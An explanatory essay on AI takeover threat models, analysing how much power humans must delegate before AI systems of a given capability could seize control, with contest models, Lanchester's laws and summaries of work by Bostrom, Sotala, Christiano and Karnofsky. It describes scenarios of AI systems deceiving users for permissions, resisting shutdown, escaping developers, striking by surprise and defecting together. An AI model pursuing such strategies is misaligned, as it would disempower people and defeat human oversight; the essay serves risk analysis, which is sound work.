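# How AI capability changes the amount of delegation needed for a takeover

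## Takeover, capability and delegation

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems seize power from humanity as a whole, in a way that humans did not intend and cannot reverse. Experts disagree about whether this could ever happen. Those who take the possibility seriously often argue that the danger depends on how capable the systems are and how much people have already delegated to them. They argue that a superintelligent system could overpower humanity from a very weak starting position, while systems of roughly human ability could do so only if they already ran much of the economy and the armed forces. Most of the terms in this argument have more than one meaning in the literature, and the argument's plausibility depends on which meanings are used.

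### What counts as a takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) uses "takeover" for cases where AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. Gaining power does not always disempower others, because power can mean two things. Bales uses "power-to" for the capacity to do a broad range of things and "power-over" for the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other has lost something by definition, but a party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while leaving everyone else better able to live as they like. So an AI system that accumulates money, technology and computing hardware has not taken over just by doing so.

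Bales names several ways humanity could lose power. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer secure food, shelter and the other things a decent life requires. Disenfranchisement, the subject of most writing on takeover, means that humanity loses the influence it would otherwise have had over where civilisation goes. Disenfranchisement can happen without incapacitation. Bales imagines humans who keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy, so that humans have no say in most of what happens. Calling that a seizure is a stretch, since humanity never held the galaxy. The argument about delegation concerns the more drastic case in which AI systems end up deciding what happens on Earth.

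Even in a very bad accident, an AI system that isn't seeking power can do only as much harm as its delegated power allows, and it will not resist being switched off. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it. A system attempting a takeover can try to gain more power than people gave it, so the initial delegation does not limit the harm in the same way.

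Human misuse of AI is different from an AI takeover. If a general or company director uses AI to seize a country, most people lose power, but some humans intended the result and end up in charge.

A slow loss of influence, in which no AI system seizes anything, is the hardest case to keep separate from takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without anyone planning it. Firms and governments replace human labour and judgement with AI because the AI is cheaper or better, and those that hold back lose out to those that do not. Institutions have served people tolerably well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and much of the pressure to serve people would disappear with that need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, classes this as "passive" loss of control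 and reserves "active" for systems that undermine human control themselves. A takeover is active in this sense, but the slow process still matters to it because a society partway through has already given AI systems much of what systems of ordinary ability would need to attempt one.

### Capability

Capability is what an AI system can accomplish with given resources and access, including planning, research, persuasion and computer security. A system that can write persuasive letters cannot persuade anyone by email until someone connects it to an email account. The connection changes what it can do in the world, but it would be confusing to call the system itself more capable. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such connections from capability by calling them affordances.

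Carlsmith lists several uses of "human-level AI": a system that is in some generic sense as intelligent as a person, a system that can do whatever a given person can do (it is unclear whether an average one or the best one), and a stage of automation at which unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. The last is by far the most demanding, and it describes an economy more than a machine. In the takeover argument, "roughly human-level AI" means AI that can do about what skilled people can do at a computer, regardless of its speed or the number of copies. A million copies of a system, each no more capable than a competent engineer but working many times faster, would still count, although no human organisation has ever had a comparable workforce.

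Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field that matters for gaining power. This definition adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, which covers virtually all fields of interest. Which fields yield power depends on the state of the world, but Carlsmith's list is a reasonable start: scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Carlsmith uses a much lower bar in his own analysis, where AI only has to beat the best humans at some set of such tasks, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

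One reason for that doubt is that capability is made up of many abilities. Systems can still be ranked. Carlsmith notes that which house is better to live in also depends on many things, yet a mansion is better than a shack. Ranking is harder when systems are less clearly different. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* highlights the finding that a system may solve advanced problems but struggle with simpler ones. The safety report lists abilities relevant to loss of control, including deception, evading oversight, persuasion, acting on long plans and making copies of oneself, and says experts disagree about which combination of abilities, and at what level, would be enough for it to happen. Stix and colleagues add that AI developers usually set their danger thresholds one ability at a time, and that there is no accepted way to account for abilities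 that compound.

By delegating, people can give a system something it could not have obtained itself. A system that is poor at breaking into computers needs someone to give it the password, while one that is very good at it may not, even if the two have the same average score across all tests. The claim that less delegation is needed as capability rises therefore simplifies a relation with many dimensions. It is most reliable when one system is better than another at everything relevant.

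### Delegation

Delegation, in the sense that matters for takeover, means the tasks, access and authority that humans have given to AI systems. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) likewise argues that delegating involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting a job into pieces. Three properties describe how much humans have delegated.

One factor is how much work people hand over, weighted by what depends on that work. Stix and colleagues contrast a military AI system that transcribes archived documents with one that helps choose targets. Transcribing a million pages confers less power than taking part in a handful of targeting decisions.

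Delegation also depends on how much a system may do without asking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by the user's role. These run from operator, who makes the plans and calls on the AI for help, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who only watches. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose this level independently of capability. They can make a very capable system consult its user before each action, or let a program that only does arithmetic run all day unsupervised. If they are right, capability and delegation are separate variables, and both need watching.

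The third property is how hard the delegation is to take back. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with software agents acting through people's online accounts, includes revocability in its definition of delegation, because delegation without it starts to look like a transfer. But a legal right to revoke can be of little use in practice. If an electricity company dismisses its human dispatchers and lets AI systems balance the grid, it can cancel the systems' access in a minute, but it can't run the grid without them. Embedding is delegation that institutions have come to depend on, so that withdrawing it is slow or costly. It differs from what Tomašev and colleagues call reversibility, which is whether the effects of a particular task can be undone. For example, a bank may be able to dismiss an AI trader easily but have no way to cancel the trades it has made.

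An organisation chart doesn't show how much decision-making has been delegated to an AI in practice. Suppose a minister has an AI adviser with no authority to sign documents, spend money or give orders. The minister is busy and the advice has been good for years, so the minister approves every recommendation. The adviser is then making the decisions, even though the minister formally makes all of them.

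*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects whose merits are unknown at first. The boss learns the merits with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss picks the project she likes best. An uninformed boss approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate therefore determines the outcome with probability (1 − E) × e. For illustration, suppose a minister learns the merits in 5% of decisions and an AI adviser in 90%. The adviser then determines 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, of decisions without any formal authority. Overload and urgency both lower E, and a government that uses AI to handle more business faster will have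 plenty of both. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar of politicians who nominally make the law but rely on AI systems for what to pass and how to write it.

The adviser's control is real but may be fragile. In the model, the boss goes along because the subordinate's aims are close enough to her own. If the minister stops believing this of the adviser, it loses its power almost immediately, unless nobody left in the ministry can judge the questions without it. A system that operates the grid directly keeps control until somebody removes it. Counting only formal permissions would miss the adviser's control, but looking at influence alone would make that control seem as secure as the grid controller's.

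### Acquired access

People give an AI system everything described so far. Acquired access is the resources or authority it obtains by its own efforts, such as money it makes for itself, computers it breaks into, or people it wins over.

Work on loss of control often groups the power humans give an AI system with the power it gains for itself, because either can be used to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes settings in which systems "have or can gain" the access they would need to cause harm, and Stix and colleagues define a dangerous state of the world partly by the access a system has or could get, whether through humans or independently. But the two need to be separated when asking how much delegation a takeover requires. Any AI system that takes over will end up with enormous power, and the dispute is over how much of it humans must have handed over beforehand.

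The line between delegated and acquired access is not perfectly sharp, and many real cases would fall somewhere between the two. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting further permissions. Permissions gained this way count as acquired access, even though a human granted them, because the system obtained them by deceit. If an assistant instead earns wider duties through good, honest work, and the people giving it those duties understand what they are handing over, the access is delegated.

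### The two pictures

In one takeover scenario, whose best-known version is Bostrom's, a single superintelligent system starts with only the hardware it runs on, a narrow channel to the outside world and a few people who talk to it. It acquires the rest of its access itself. Because it is far better than any human at strategy, research, persuasion and computer security, that access grows faster than anyone can notice and respond. At some point it has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to achieve complete world domination. The fatal decision in this scenario is to build the system and turn it on, and decisions about where to deploy AI in the economy play little part.

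In the other picture, many AI systems, none of them cleverer than a skilled professional, already manage supply chains, move money, keep the power on and operate weapons. People gave them these roles deliberately, through a long series of decisions that each looked reasonable. Then a great many of the systems turn against their operators at about the same time. This is called correlated defection, and it does not require the systems to conspire, because copies of one model share its flaws and a single event could set them all off. Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, two writers on AI risk, gave influential accounts of this kind. Bales describes a similar scenario, in which AI systems outnumber humans, outdo them in many fields, sit inside military and economic institutions, and could seize further power "at least if they could coordinate". If only a few systems defect, humans can turn the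 rest against them.

Bales lists several claims that help explain why AI systems would be well placed to gain more power, including that they will be more capable than humans, that they will be more numerous, and that people will voluntarily hand them substantial power. The common argument is that this handover is essential to a takeover by less capable systems but nearly unnecessary for systems that are capable enough. Intermediate cases are just as possible, including a superintelligence that people have put in charge of everything.

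This discussion concerns whether AI systems could take over, and leaves aside whether they would want to. Separating the two questions is standard. Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* treats being capable of disempowering humanity and trying to do so as distinct premises, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses a system's abilities apart from its propensity to use them harmfully. The questions are easy to separate for a single system, because we can suppose that it tries to take over and ask what would happen. With many systems, we have to suppose that they try together, which brings back some of the question of motive. Bales notes that whether they would do so depends partly on whether they can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, and partly on whether humans have anything to offer them in an alliance.

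How much must humans have delegated to AI systems of a given capability before those systems would probably succeed if they tried to take power? How does that amount fall as the systems become more capable?

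## The argument stated exactly, with a simple model

The common argument about takeover and delegation has four premises.

1. AI systems cannot take over by thinking alone. They need some power in the world, such as control of money, machines, computers, weapons or people.
2. Humans delegated whatever power the systems have, or the systems acquired it by their own efforts.
3. From the same starting position, more capable systems acquire more.
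4. More capable systems also achieve more with each unit of power they hold.

If all four are true, the delegation threshold falls as AI systems become more capable. This threshold is the smallest amount of prior delegation with which AI systems of a given capability would probably succeed at a takeover.

Few people dispute that a takeover needs real-world power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that cognitive ability does not automatically bring physical, economic, institutional or political power, although even a text window can be enough if people act on what appears in it. The paper lists delegated authority, unauthorised operations and indirect influence over people with authority as separate routes to consequential action. The premises above divide power only into delegated and acquired, so indirect influence counts as delegated if the system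 earned it honestly and as acquired if it used deceit.

The claims that capable systems acquire more power and use it better apply only to abilities that matter for power. They also assume that human defences stay fixed. If banks and armies protect themselves with equally good AI, a more capable attacker may be no better off than before.

The four premises imply that the threshold falls as AI becomes more capable, but not how far it falls. Someone could accept all four and still believe that it falls only from 50% of the economy for a human-level system to 45% for a superintelligence. The common argument adds two estimates, that the threshold is very high for roughly human-level AI and close to zero for superintelligence. Neither follows from the premises, and most of the disagreement is about these estimates.

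### Sotala's analysis

Most parts of this argument appear in the work of Kaj Sotala, an AI risk researcher. Critics had complained that takeover scenarios require every event in a chain to happen: the AI has to escape, become powerful, and do so before anyone notices. Sotala replied in a series of blog posts, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), that each step has several possible routes, any one of which could be enough.

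One step is gaining a decisive advantage. In some routes, AI power jumps suddenly, for example because an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still. In others, power shifts gradually to machines because they do more jobs more cheaply, faster or with fewer errors. Sotala notes that these routes can combine. An AI that has slowly gained control of large parts of society could later find a way to make itself far more capable.

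Another step is becoming free to act. An AI might escape from its developers. Its owners might also release it to save money or keep up with competitors, because they think it is safe or deserves freedom, or because they are desperate enough to take their chances with a dangerous AI, as a government losing a war might be. Or the AI might stay confined but end up in control because everyone follows its advice. Sotala gives the example of robots that locate snipers and point them out to soldiers. Soldiers who have learned to trust the robot are more or less carrying out its orders already, so arming it would change little. In the terms used here, escape is acquired access, release is delegation, and the trusted adviser has real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

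Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* summarises a 2018 book chapter and arranges these possibilities in a table. The table lists sources of AI capability separately from ways of achieving autonomy, which lets readers combine them and consider, for example, a weak system that acts freely or a strong one that is closely guarded. In Sotala's "classic takeover", a single AI improves itself and escapes. In the "gradual takeover", companies, governments and individuals have handed so much over to many AIs that they can no longer do without them. In a less familiar combination, an AI only advises Google on strategy, but its advice is so good that Google becomes too powerful for society to stop, and the AI in effect runs the company.

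The table does not fully separate capability from delegation. It lists "gradual shift in power" as a source of capability, although giving a system more responsibility does not make it better at anything. Sotala uses "capability" to mean something closer to overall power.

Sotala adds two refinements that matter for the threshold. The first is the idea of crucial capabilities, the abilities an AI would need to take over the world. People worry about superintelligence because they assume it would have these abilities, but an AI with only these abilities would be just as dangerous. Sotala's candidates include social manipulation and cyberwarfare. How good an AI would have to be at them depends on the defences it faces, so the threshold can't be defined by a fixed test score.

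The other refinement adds a lower threshold of power. Besides Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, Sotala defines a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here could mean ten million or more deaths. AI systems could therefore cause a catastrophe with less delegation than they would need for a takeover.

AI systems might also attempt a takeover before they are ready. Suppose two systems could each gain a decisive advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first. A system might therefore act despite a low chance of success because it expects that chance to shrink. The delegation threshold is the point at which an attempt would probably succeed, but attempts below it could still kill a great many people.

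### A contest between two sides

A small model makes the argument easier to examine. It is an illustration, not an estimate, because nobody has measured any of its quantities for a real takeover.

"Decisive capacity" is everything that would help decide a struggle between AI systems and humans, including weapons, computers, factories, power stations, transport, communications and the people who run them. Let D be the share of decisive capacity that AI systems run because humans delegated it to them. Humans run the remaining 1 − D. Let q be how effectively AI systems use each unit of capacity compared with humans. If q = 4, one unit run by AI systems achieves as much as four units run by humans.

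If strengths simply add up, the AI side has strength qD and the human side has strength 1 − D. The AI side wins when

qD > 1 − D,

which rearranges to

D > 1/(1 + q).

The delegation threshold is therefore 1/(1 + q). AI systems that are no better than humans at using what they control need half of all decisive capacity. Systems that are nine times as effective need 10%, and systems that are 99 times as effective need 1%.

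The model puts a number on premise 4, that capable systems use power better. It leaves out acquired access for the moment. It also treats q as a property of the whole side, although an AI system might be a hundred times better than people at managing a computer network and no better at running a coal mine. Capability is different from q, since doubling a system's speed or test score might do much less than double what it gets out of a power station.

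The rule that strengths add is a strong assumption too. In many fights, having more units is worth more than having better ones.

### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov independently worked out equations for how two armies wear each other down. In the first of Lanchester's two cases, each soldier can fight only one opponent at a time, as when lines of spearmen meet. An army's strength is then its numbers multiplied by the effectiveness of each soldier. This is the linear law, and it gives the additive threshold above.

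In the second case, soldiers have guns and can aim at anyone on the other side. If army A has firepower α per soldier and army B has firepower β, each side loses soldiers at a rate set by the other side's total firepower:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

These equations keep the quantity αA² − βB² constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, B reaches zero first and A wins. An army's strength is therefore its firepower per soldier multiplied by the square of its numbers, so this is called the square law. Numbers are squared because a larger army both does more damage and spreads the damage it receives over more soldiers. If 200 soldiers fight 100 equally good ones to the end, about 173 of the 200 survive.

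Under the square law, the AI side wins against the humans when qD² > (1 − D)², which happens when D exceeds 1/(1 + √q).

| Effectiveness of AI per unit (q) | Threshold if strengths add | Threshold under the square law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 33% |
| 9 | 10% | 25% |
| 99 | 1% | about 9% |

Under both rules, the threshold is 50% when AI systems and humans are equally effective, but it falls much more slowly with capability under the square law. To lower the threshold to 10% under that law, AI systems would have to be 81 times as effective as humans, compared with nine times if strengths add. To lower it to 1% under the square law, they would have to be 9,801 times as effective.

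Under the square law, a force is also stronger when it fights together. A force of 100 can beat 140 equally good soldiers if it meets them in two groups of 70, and about 14 of the 100 survive. AI systems that turned on their operators at different times would be weaker for the same reason. If humans could fight them in four equal groups, one after another, systems with q = 4 would need 50% of decisive capacity, where a united force would need 33%. Humans would have the same problem if AI systems could fight their countries one at a time. When strengths simply add, splitting a force into groups makes no difference.

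Lanchester's square law fits some parts of a takeover badly. It describes losses that build up over time, so it fails when one side strikes first and removes much of the other at once. It assumes that each unit can disable only one opposing unit at a time, while an AI system with control of a network might shut down thousands of machines with one command. It also assumes that both sides can bring all their forces to bear, which even ordinary armies cannot do. Records of past battles suggest that the ratio of forces is a poor guide to who won. Outside a war, it is not clear what attrition would mean, for example when someone takes control of a bank's accounts without wearing the bank down.

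Military modellers often use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise between the linear and square laws. That would give a threshold of about 19% for q = 9. At the same q, the threshold ranges from 10% to 25% depending on the exponent, and nobody has good evidence for which exponent to use in this setting.

### Surprise, withdrawal and acquired access

Surprise is easy to add. Suppose that an attack disables a fraction s of human capacity before humans can respond. If strengths add, the AI side now wins when qD > (1 − s)(1 − D), and the threshold becomes

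(1 − s)/(1 − s + q).

If AI systems are no more effective than humans, disabling half of human capacity at the outset cuts the threshold from 50% to 33%. Disabling 90% cuts it to about 9%, the same threshold that a tenfold advantage in effectiveness would produce without surprise. The formula also covers humans who don't resist because, for instance, they haven't noticed, don't believe the warnings or have sided with the AI systems.

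A large s can come from capability or delegation. An AI system might be able to disable communications because it is extremely good at computer security, or because a government put it in charge of communications. Someone who assumes a large s and a small D has to explain how such a small share of capacity makes so much disruption possible.

Humans can also act first. If they withdraw 90% of the capacity that AI systems run, and neither side can then use it, the threshold for q = 9 rises from 10% to about 53%. If humans can immediately run the withdrawn capacity themselves, no amount of delegation is enough for a takeover. Embedding matters because it makes it harder for humans to withdraw the capacity and to run it themselves.

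The model so far also assumes that every AI system defects. If some stay loyal and fight for the humans, the threshold rises steeply. With q = 4, it rises from 20% to 33% if a quarter of AI-run capacity stays loyal. If half stays loyal, the loyal and defecting AI systems cancel out, and the humans win with whatever capacity they still run themselves.

Acquired access, by contrast, lowers the threshold, by an amount that depends on how acquisition works. If AI systems can take a fixed share a of decisive capacity from humans regardless of where they start, the threshold is 1/(1 + q) − a. With q = 9, systems that can take 4% need humans to delegate only 6%, and systems that can take more than 10% need no prior delegation. Without acquisition, an advantage in effectiveness can make the threshold very small but not zero.

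Acquisition might instead multiply whatever the systems already hold, just as an investor's profits depend on the initial stake. If each delegated unit lets them gain four more, the threshold for q = 9 falls from 10% to 2%. The threshold keeps falling as acquisition improves but never reaches zero, because a system that starts with nothing has nothing to multiply. A superintelligence in a box is somewhere between these cases. It needs some contact with the outside world, but one conversation might be as useful to it as a thousand.

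### Substitutes or complements

Someone who doubts that a superintelligence could win from a very weak position may still think that intelligence is useful, but only together with other things. Economists would ask whether capability and delegation are substitutes, so that plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other, or complements, so that each is worth little without the other.

Let C be a system's capability, with human level set at 1. Let D be the amount of delegation, measured relative to what human-level systems would need for a takeover, so 0.1 means a tenth of that amount. A takeover requires that C and D, combined in some way, reach 1.

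A Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights multiplies capability (C) by delegation (D) and takes the square root. The requirement is √(C × D) = 1, so D = 1/C. Raising capability from 1 to 10 cuts the required delegation from 1 to 0.1, and raising it to 100 cuts the requirement to 0.01.

The harmonic mean behaves very differently. The requirement is 2/(1/C + 1/D) = 1, which gives

D = 1/(2 − 1/C).

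A tenfold increase in capability now reduces the required delegation only to 0.53. As C grows, 1/C approaches zero, so D never drops below 0.5. If human-level systems needed half of the world's decisive capacity, even a perfect intelligence would need a quarter of it.

The dispute about superintelligence is largely about how high this floor is. People who expect a superintelligence to win from a single computer think the floor is at or near zero, while those who think even the smartest machine would need factories, armies and willing helpers put it much higher. Both groups can agree that more capable systems need less delegation.

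*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) makes a similar argument about economic growth. It divides the economy into physical production and intelligence. A smarter controller can reduce waste in a car factory, but it can't make the machines exceed their mechanical limits. If intelligence and physical inputs are complements, output approaches a finite ceiling as AI grows without limit and the physical inputs stay fixed. A given job therefore needs a minimum amount of physical input, however much AI is available. If they are substitutes, there is no ceiling and no such minimum.

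Kording and Marinescu's model uses a family of functions with a parameter called the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Cobb-Douglas has an elasticity of 1 and the harmonic mean has an elasticity of 0.5. Nobody has directly measured the elasticity between intelligence and physical inputs, so they take 0.6 from studies of capital and labour in American manufacturing and try values between 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows what those values would mean for takeover if they applied to capability and delegation with equal weights.

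| Capability | Required delegation, elasticity 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Elasticity 0.9 | Elasticity 0.6 | Elasticity 0.5 (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| No limit | approaches 0 | 0.002 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Every value below 1 makes capability and delegation complements and produces a floor. But at 0.9, the floor is only one five-hundredth of the human-level requirement. So even if intelligence and physical inputs are complements, a superintelligence might not need wide delegation.

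The floor also depends on the weights. In their baseline, Kording and Marinescu give the physical sector a weight of 0.2, which they chose to illustrate a particular pattern in wages. With that weight, the floor at an elasticity of 0.6 would be about 0.09 instead of 0.35.

With an elasticity above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the required delegation reaches zero at some finite level of capability. At an elasticity of 2 with equal weights, this happens when capability is four times the human level. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the model is Cobb-Douglas, which multiplies the inputs, so zero delegation means zero power however capable the system is. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying risk factors because a single zero makes the whole result zero, which needs to be justified for the particular route to harm.

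The contest model can also have a floor, because its threshold approaches zero only if q can grow without limit. If the best possible use of a power station or a port is four times as good as human use, q cannot exceed 4 and the additive threshold cannot fall below 20%.

Chess gives a cleaner example of skill making up for material. The blog post *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes games between an amateur rated about 1,100 and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which started each game without one rook. The amateur needed about 20 games to get a draw and about 30 more to win. A reader commenting on the post describes another program that starts without its queen and still plays at a rating between 2,000 and 2,900 on the website Lichess, depending on the time allowed. Its developers trained it against a model of strong human players, so it learned to exploit the mistakes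 people make. A program that expects perfect replies gives up most of its attacking chances when it is behind. How much material a player's skill can replace therefore depends partly on how well that player understands the opponent. Skill can't replace all of it, since nobody can checkmate with a king alone. The real world allows far more possible moves than chess, including ways to gain new resources.

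The economists' floor is hard to apply to delegation because an AI system might acquire physical resources itself. Kording and Marinescu derive their ceiling by holding physical inputs fixed. As Kording told Penn Today, "we kind of need actual stuff." An AI system trying to take over would need actual stuff too, but humans wouldn't have to delegate whatever it could buy, build or take. A high floor on physical power implies a high floor on delegation only if the system could not acquire the difference itself. The economic evidence is relevant to how much physical power a takeover would need, but it is little help in estimating how much an AI system could acquire.

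### Authority over a nuclear arsenal

Both models treat delegation as a single quantity. An example from Sotala suggests that this may be too simple. Whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with no more than human intelligence.

In one hypothetical country, AI systems do a third of all office work and drive most of the lorries. In another, they do almost no work, but one of them can order a nuclear launch. The first country has delegated far more tasks, but the second has given AI much more power to kill. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that a system of limited ability can have major consequences if it is given a critical role.

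The contest model allows for this in principle, because D is a share of decisive capacity and not of work, so launch authority could count for a great deal. But setting its weight requires knowing what would decide the struggle. The weights also depend on what the systems are trying to do. Nuclear weapons, for example, are much more useful for destroying a country than for governing it afterwards.

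The difference between a major and a decisive strategic advantage matters here. An AI system that could start a nuclear war would have a major strategic advantage, since it could cause millions of deaths, but it would not necessarily be able to take over. A war could destroy the power stations and computers it runs on, and other nuclear states would still have their own weapons. To take over, it would have to survive, keep its machinery working and stop the surviving humans from regaining control.

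The system might do better by threatening to launch, but the strength of that threat depends on what kind of authority it has. If its orders go through human officers, the officers may refuse once they realise that the system is hostile. Direct control of the weapons would make the threat more credible, at least until humans managed to remove that control. So the example shows that the amount of work AI systems do can be a very bad measure of how dangerous their position is, but not that human-level AI could take over with only a tiny amount of delegation.

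Roles can also give an AI system more power together than separately. With both launch authority and control of military communications, for example, it could send orders and prevent officers from checking them. The power of a combination therefore can't be calculated by adding up a fixed value for each role. Many combinations might be just enough for a takeover, and the delegation threshold describes the smallest of them. A few appointments could be enough to reach the threshold in one country, while another could delegate much more in total and remain safe if it kept the critical roles for humans.

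## Why roughly human-level AI would need wide delegation

People who seize a country usually start with soldiers, a large following or a post in the government they overthrow, and rarely succeed just by being cleverer than everyone else. The case that roughly human-level AI would need wide delegation starts from the same idea. Such AI has few abilities that skilled people lack, so when it tries to take money, computers or weapons, it faces banks, security teams and armies whose staff are about as able as it is. It could probably steal something, as human criminals do, but not most of what would decide a struggle with humanity.

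Roughly human-level AI systems wouldn't have a large edge in skill, so they would need other advantages to take over. One is numbers, because developers can copy AI systems, unlike human engineers. Another is existing access, because a system that already runs the power grid doesn't have to break into it. The systems would also have to act together.

In the contest model above, AI systems that use what they control only as well as people do need half of all decisive capacity for a takeover. They could hardly get that much unless people had handed over a great deal, because humans decide who runs infrastructure such as the power grid.

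This conclusion assumes that the positions AI systems gain through delegation are hard to replace. If enough copies could coordinate closely enough to take over without those positions, human-level systems would need much less delegation.

### Correlated automation failure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes AI systems that take over mainly through the positions people have given them. His scenario involves many systems that people have deployed widely and on purpose, and he doubts that a single powerful system will take its makers by surprise. Some of the deployed systems seek influence. He thinks training could easily produce influence-seeking systems, because such a system will do its job well as long as good work is the best way to gain more influence.

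At first these systems make money for their owners and give advice sensible enough that people ask for more. Occasionally one goes wrong. An automated company might run off with the money, or a law-enforcement system might seize resources to protect itself when officials try to shut it down. People notice and fix such failures, but if they fix the small ones well, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them do more.

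In Christiano's scenario, people eventually depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed at once. He calls this a correlated automation failure and expects it to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail in response to the shock, which disrupts the conditions in which others work. Those fail too, and frightened people make things worse. Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave, because they can gain more from the collapse than from continuing to serve people. Survivors can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but here they would share the world with capable systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

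This scenario requires AI to be embedded in institutions. Christiano doubts that people could withstand such a failure without a large and expensive effort to depend less on machines. The same dependence makes a quieter takeover possible, in which a military leader gives an order and nothing happens. Any attempt by the leader to respond has to go through the same automated institutions.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, complained in a comment on the post that readers would think no robot armies were involved. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. But he expected humans to lose before AI-run armies could beat a united humanity, because "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war." Humanity is seldom united, so a takeover could require much less delegation than fighting everyone at once would.

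It is hard to say how far below. The AI researcher Richard Ngo later reread the post and lowered his confidence in the scenario, partly because it didn't specify whether AI systems would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop humans from dealing with them one by one. The criticism is fair, because Christiano defines the threshold as the point beyond which people can't recover but doesn't say where that point is.

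In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), Christiano imagines AI systems that design and run factories, warehouses and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because events have become too fast and complicated for people to follow. He thinks that if all these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed. He expects this to be true in good futures as well, where people wait to delegate this much until they are confident that the systems would not try.

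In early 2023, an audience member asked Christiano whether humanity was already in this position, since a large share of it would die if the power grid failed. He replied that people would probably be all right if every system trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, turned on humanity at once. His two judgements put the threshold somewhere between the light automation of that year and a world in which AI does almost everything. That range is very wide, and its two ends differ in capability as well as delegation, because the systems in his imagined future are far more capable than those of 2023.

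### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky put more weight on the number of AI systems. He argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat people without being cleverer than them, because there could be so many AIs. To illustrate this, he drew on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used the human brain to estimate how much computing power AI might need.

Suppose that the first human-level system appears around 2036 and can do anything a person could do working remotely. Training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power that went into training could then run the system for

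10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or a little over 300 million years. That is enough for about 300 million copies working for a year each. They would outnumber the staff of Google or Intel by more than 1,000 to one and the US armed forces, reserves included, by more than 100 to one. Karnofsky put the figure at 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He treated it as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run on fewer.

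The estimated number of copies is sensitive to the inputs. Karnofsky used a running cost one tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With her central running cost and the same training run, there would be only about 30 million copies. But he noted that using her central estimates for both training and running would give more copies than he had assumed, because her training estimate was also higher. One reader objected that a company might spend all its money on training and have none left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that a company whose system proved so valuable could probably raise the same amount again.

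Computing capacity has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents has lately grown even faster. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough of today's most capable agents to work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. They estimate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents at once with a model that needs less computing power.

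So a workforce of the size Karnofsky described could exist years before 2036. The comparison is loose, though, because Li and Bye count hours regardless of the quality of the work and include every company's hardware, whereas Karnofsky imagined one developer running all the copies. Counts for a single company are extremely uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives a central estimate of 7 million for 2025, on the tasks AI could do at the time, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. When Epoch AI divided OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's, it got only about 100,000.

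Karnofsky compares 300 million extra AI workers, if they all turned against humanity, to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should be worried about such people, and that seems right. But they couldn't do physical work on Earth, and humans would still run the mines, ports and power stations. The AI systems would be worse off than those people in one way, because humans would also control the computers they run on.

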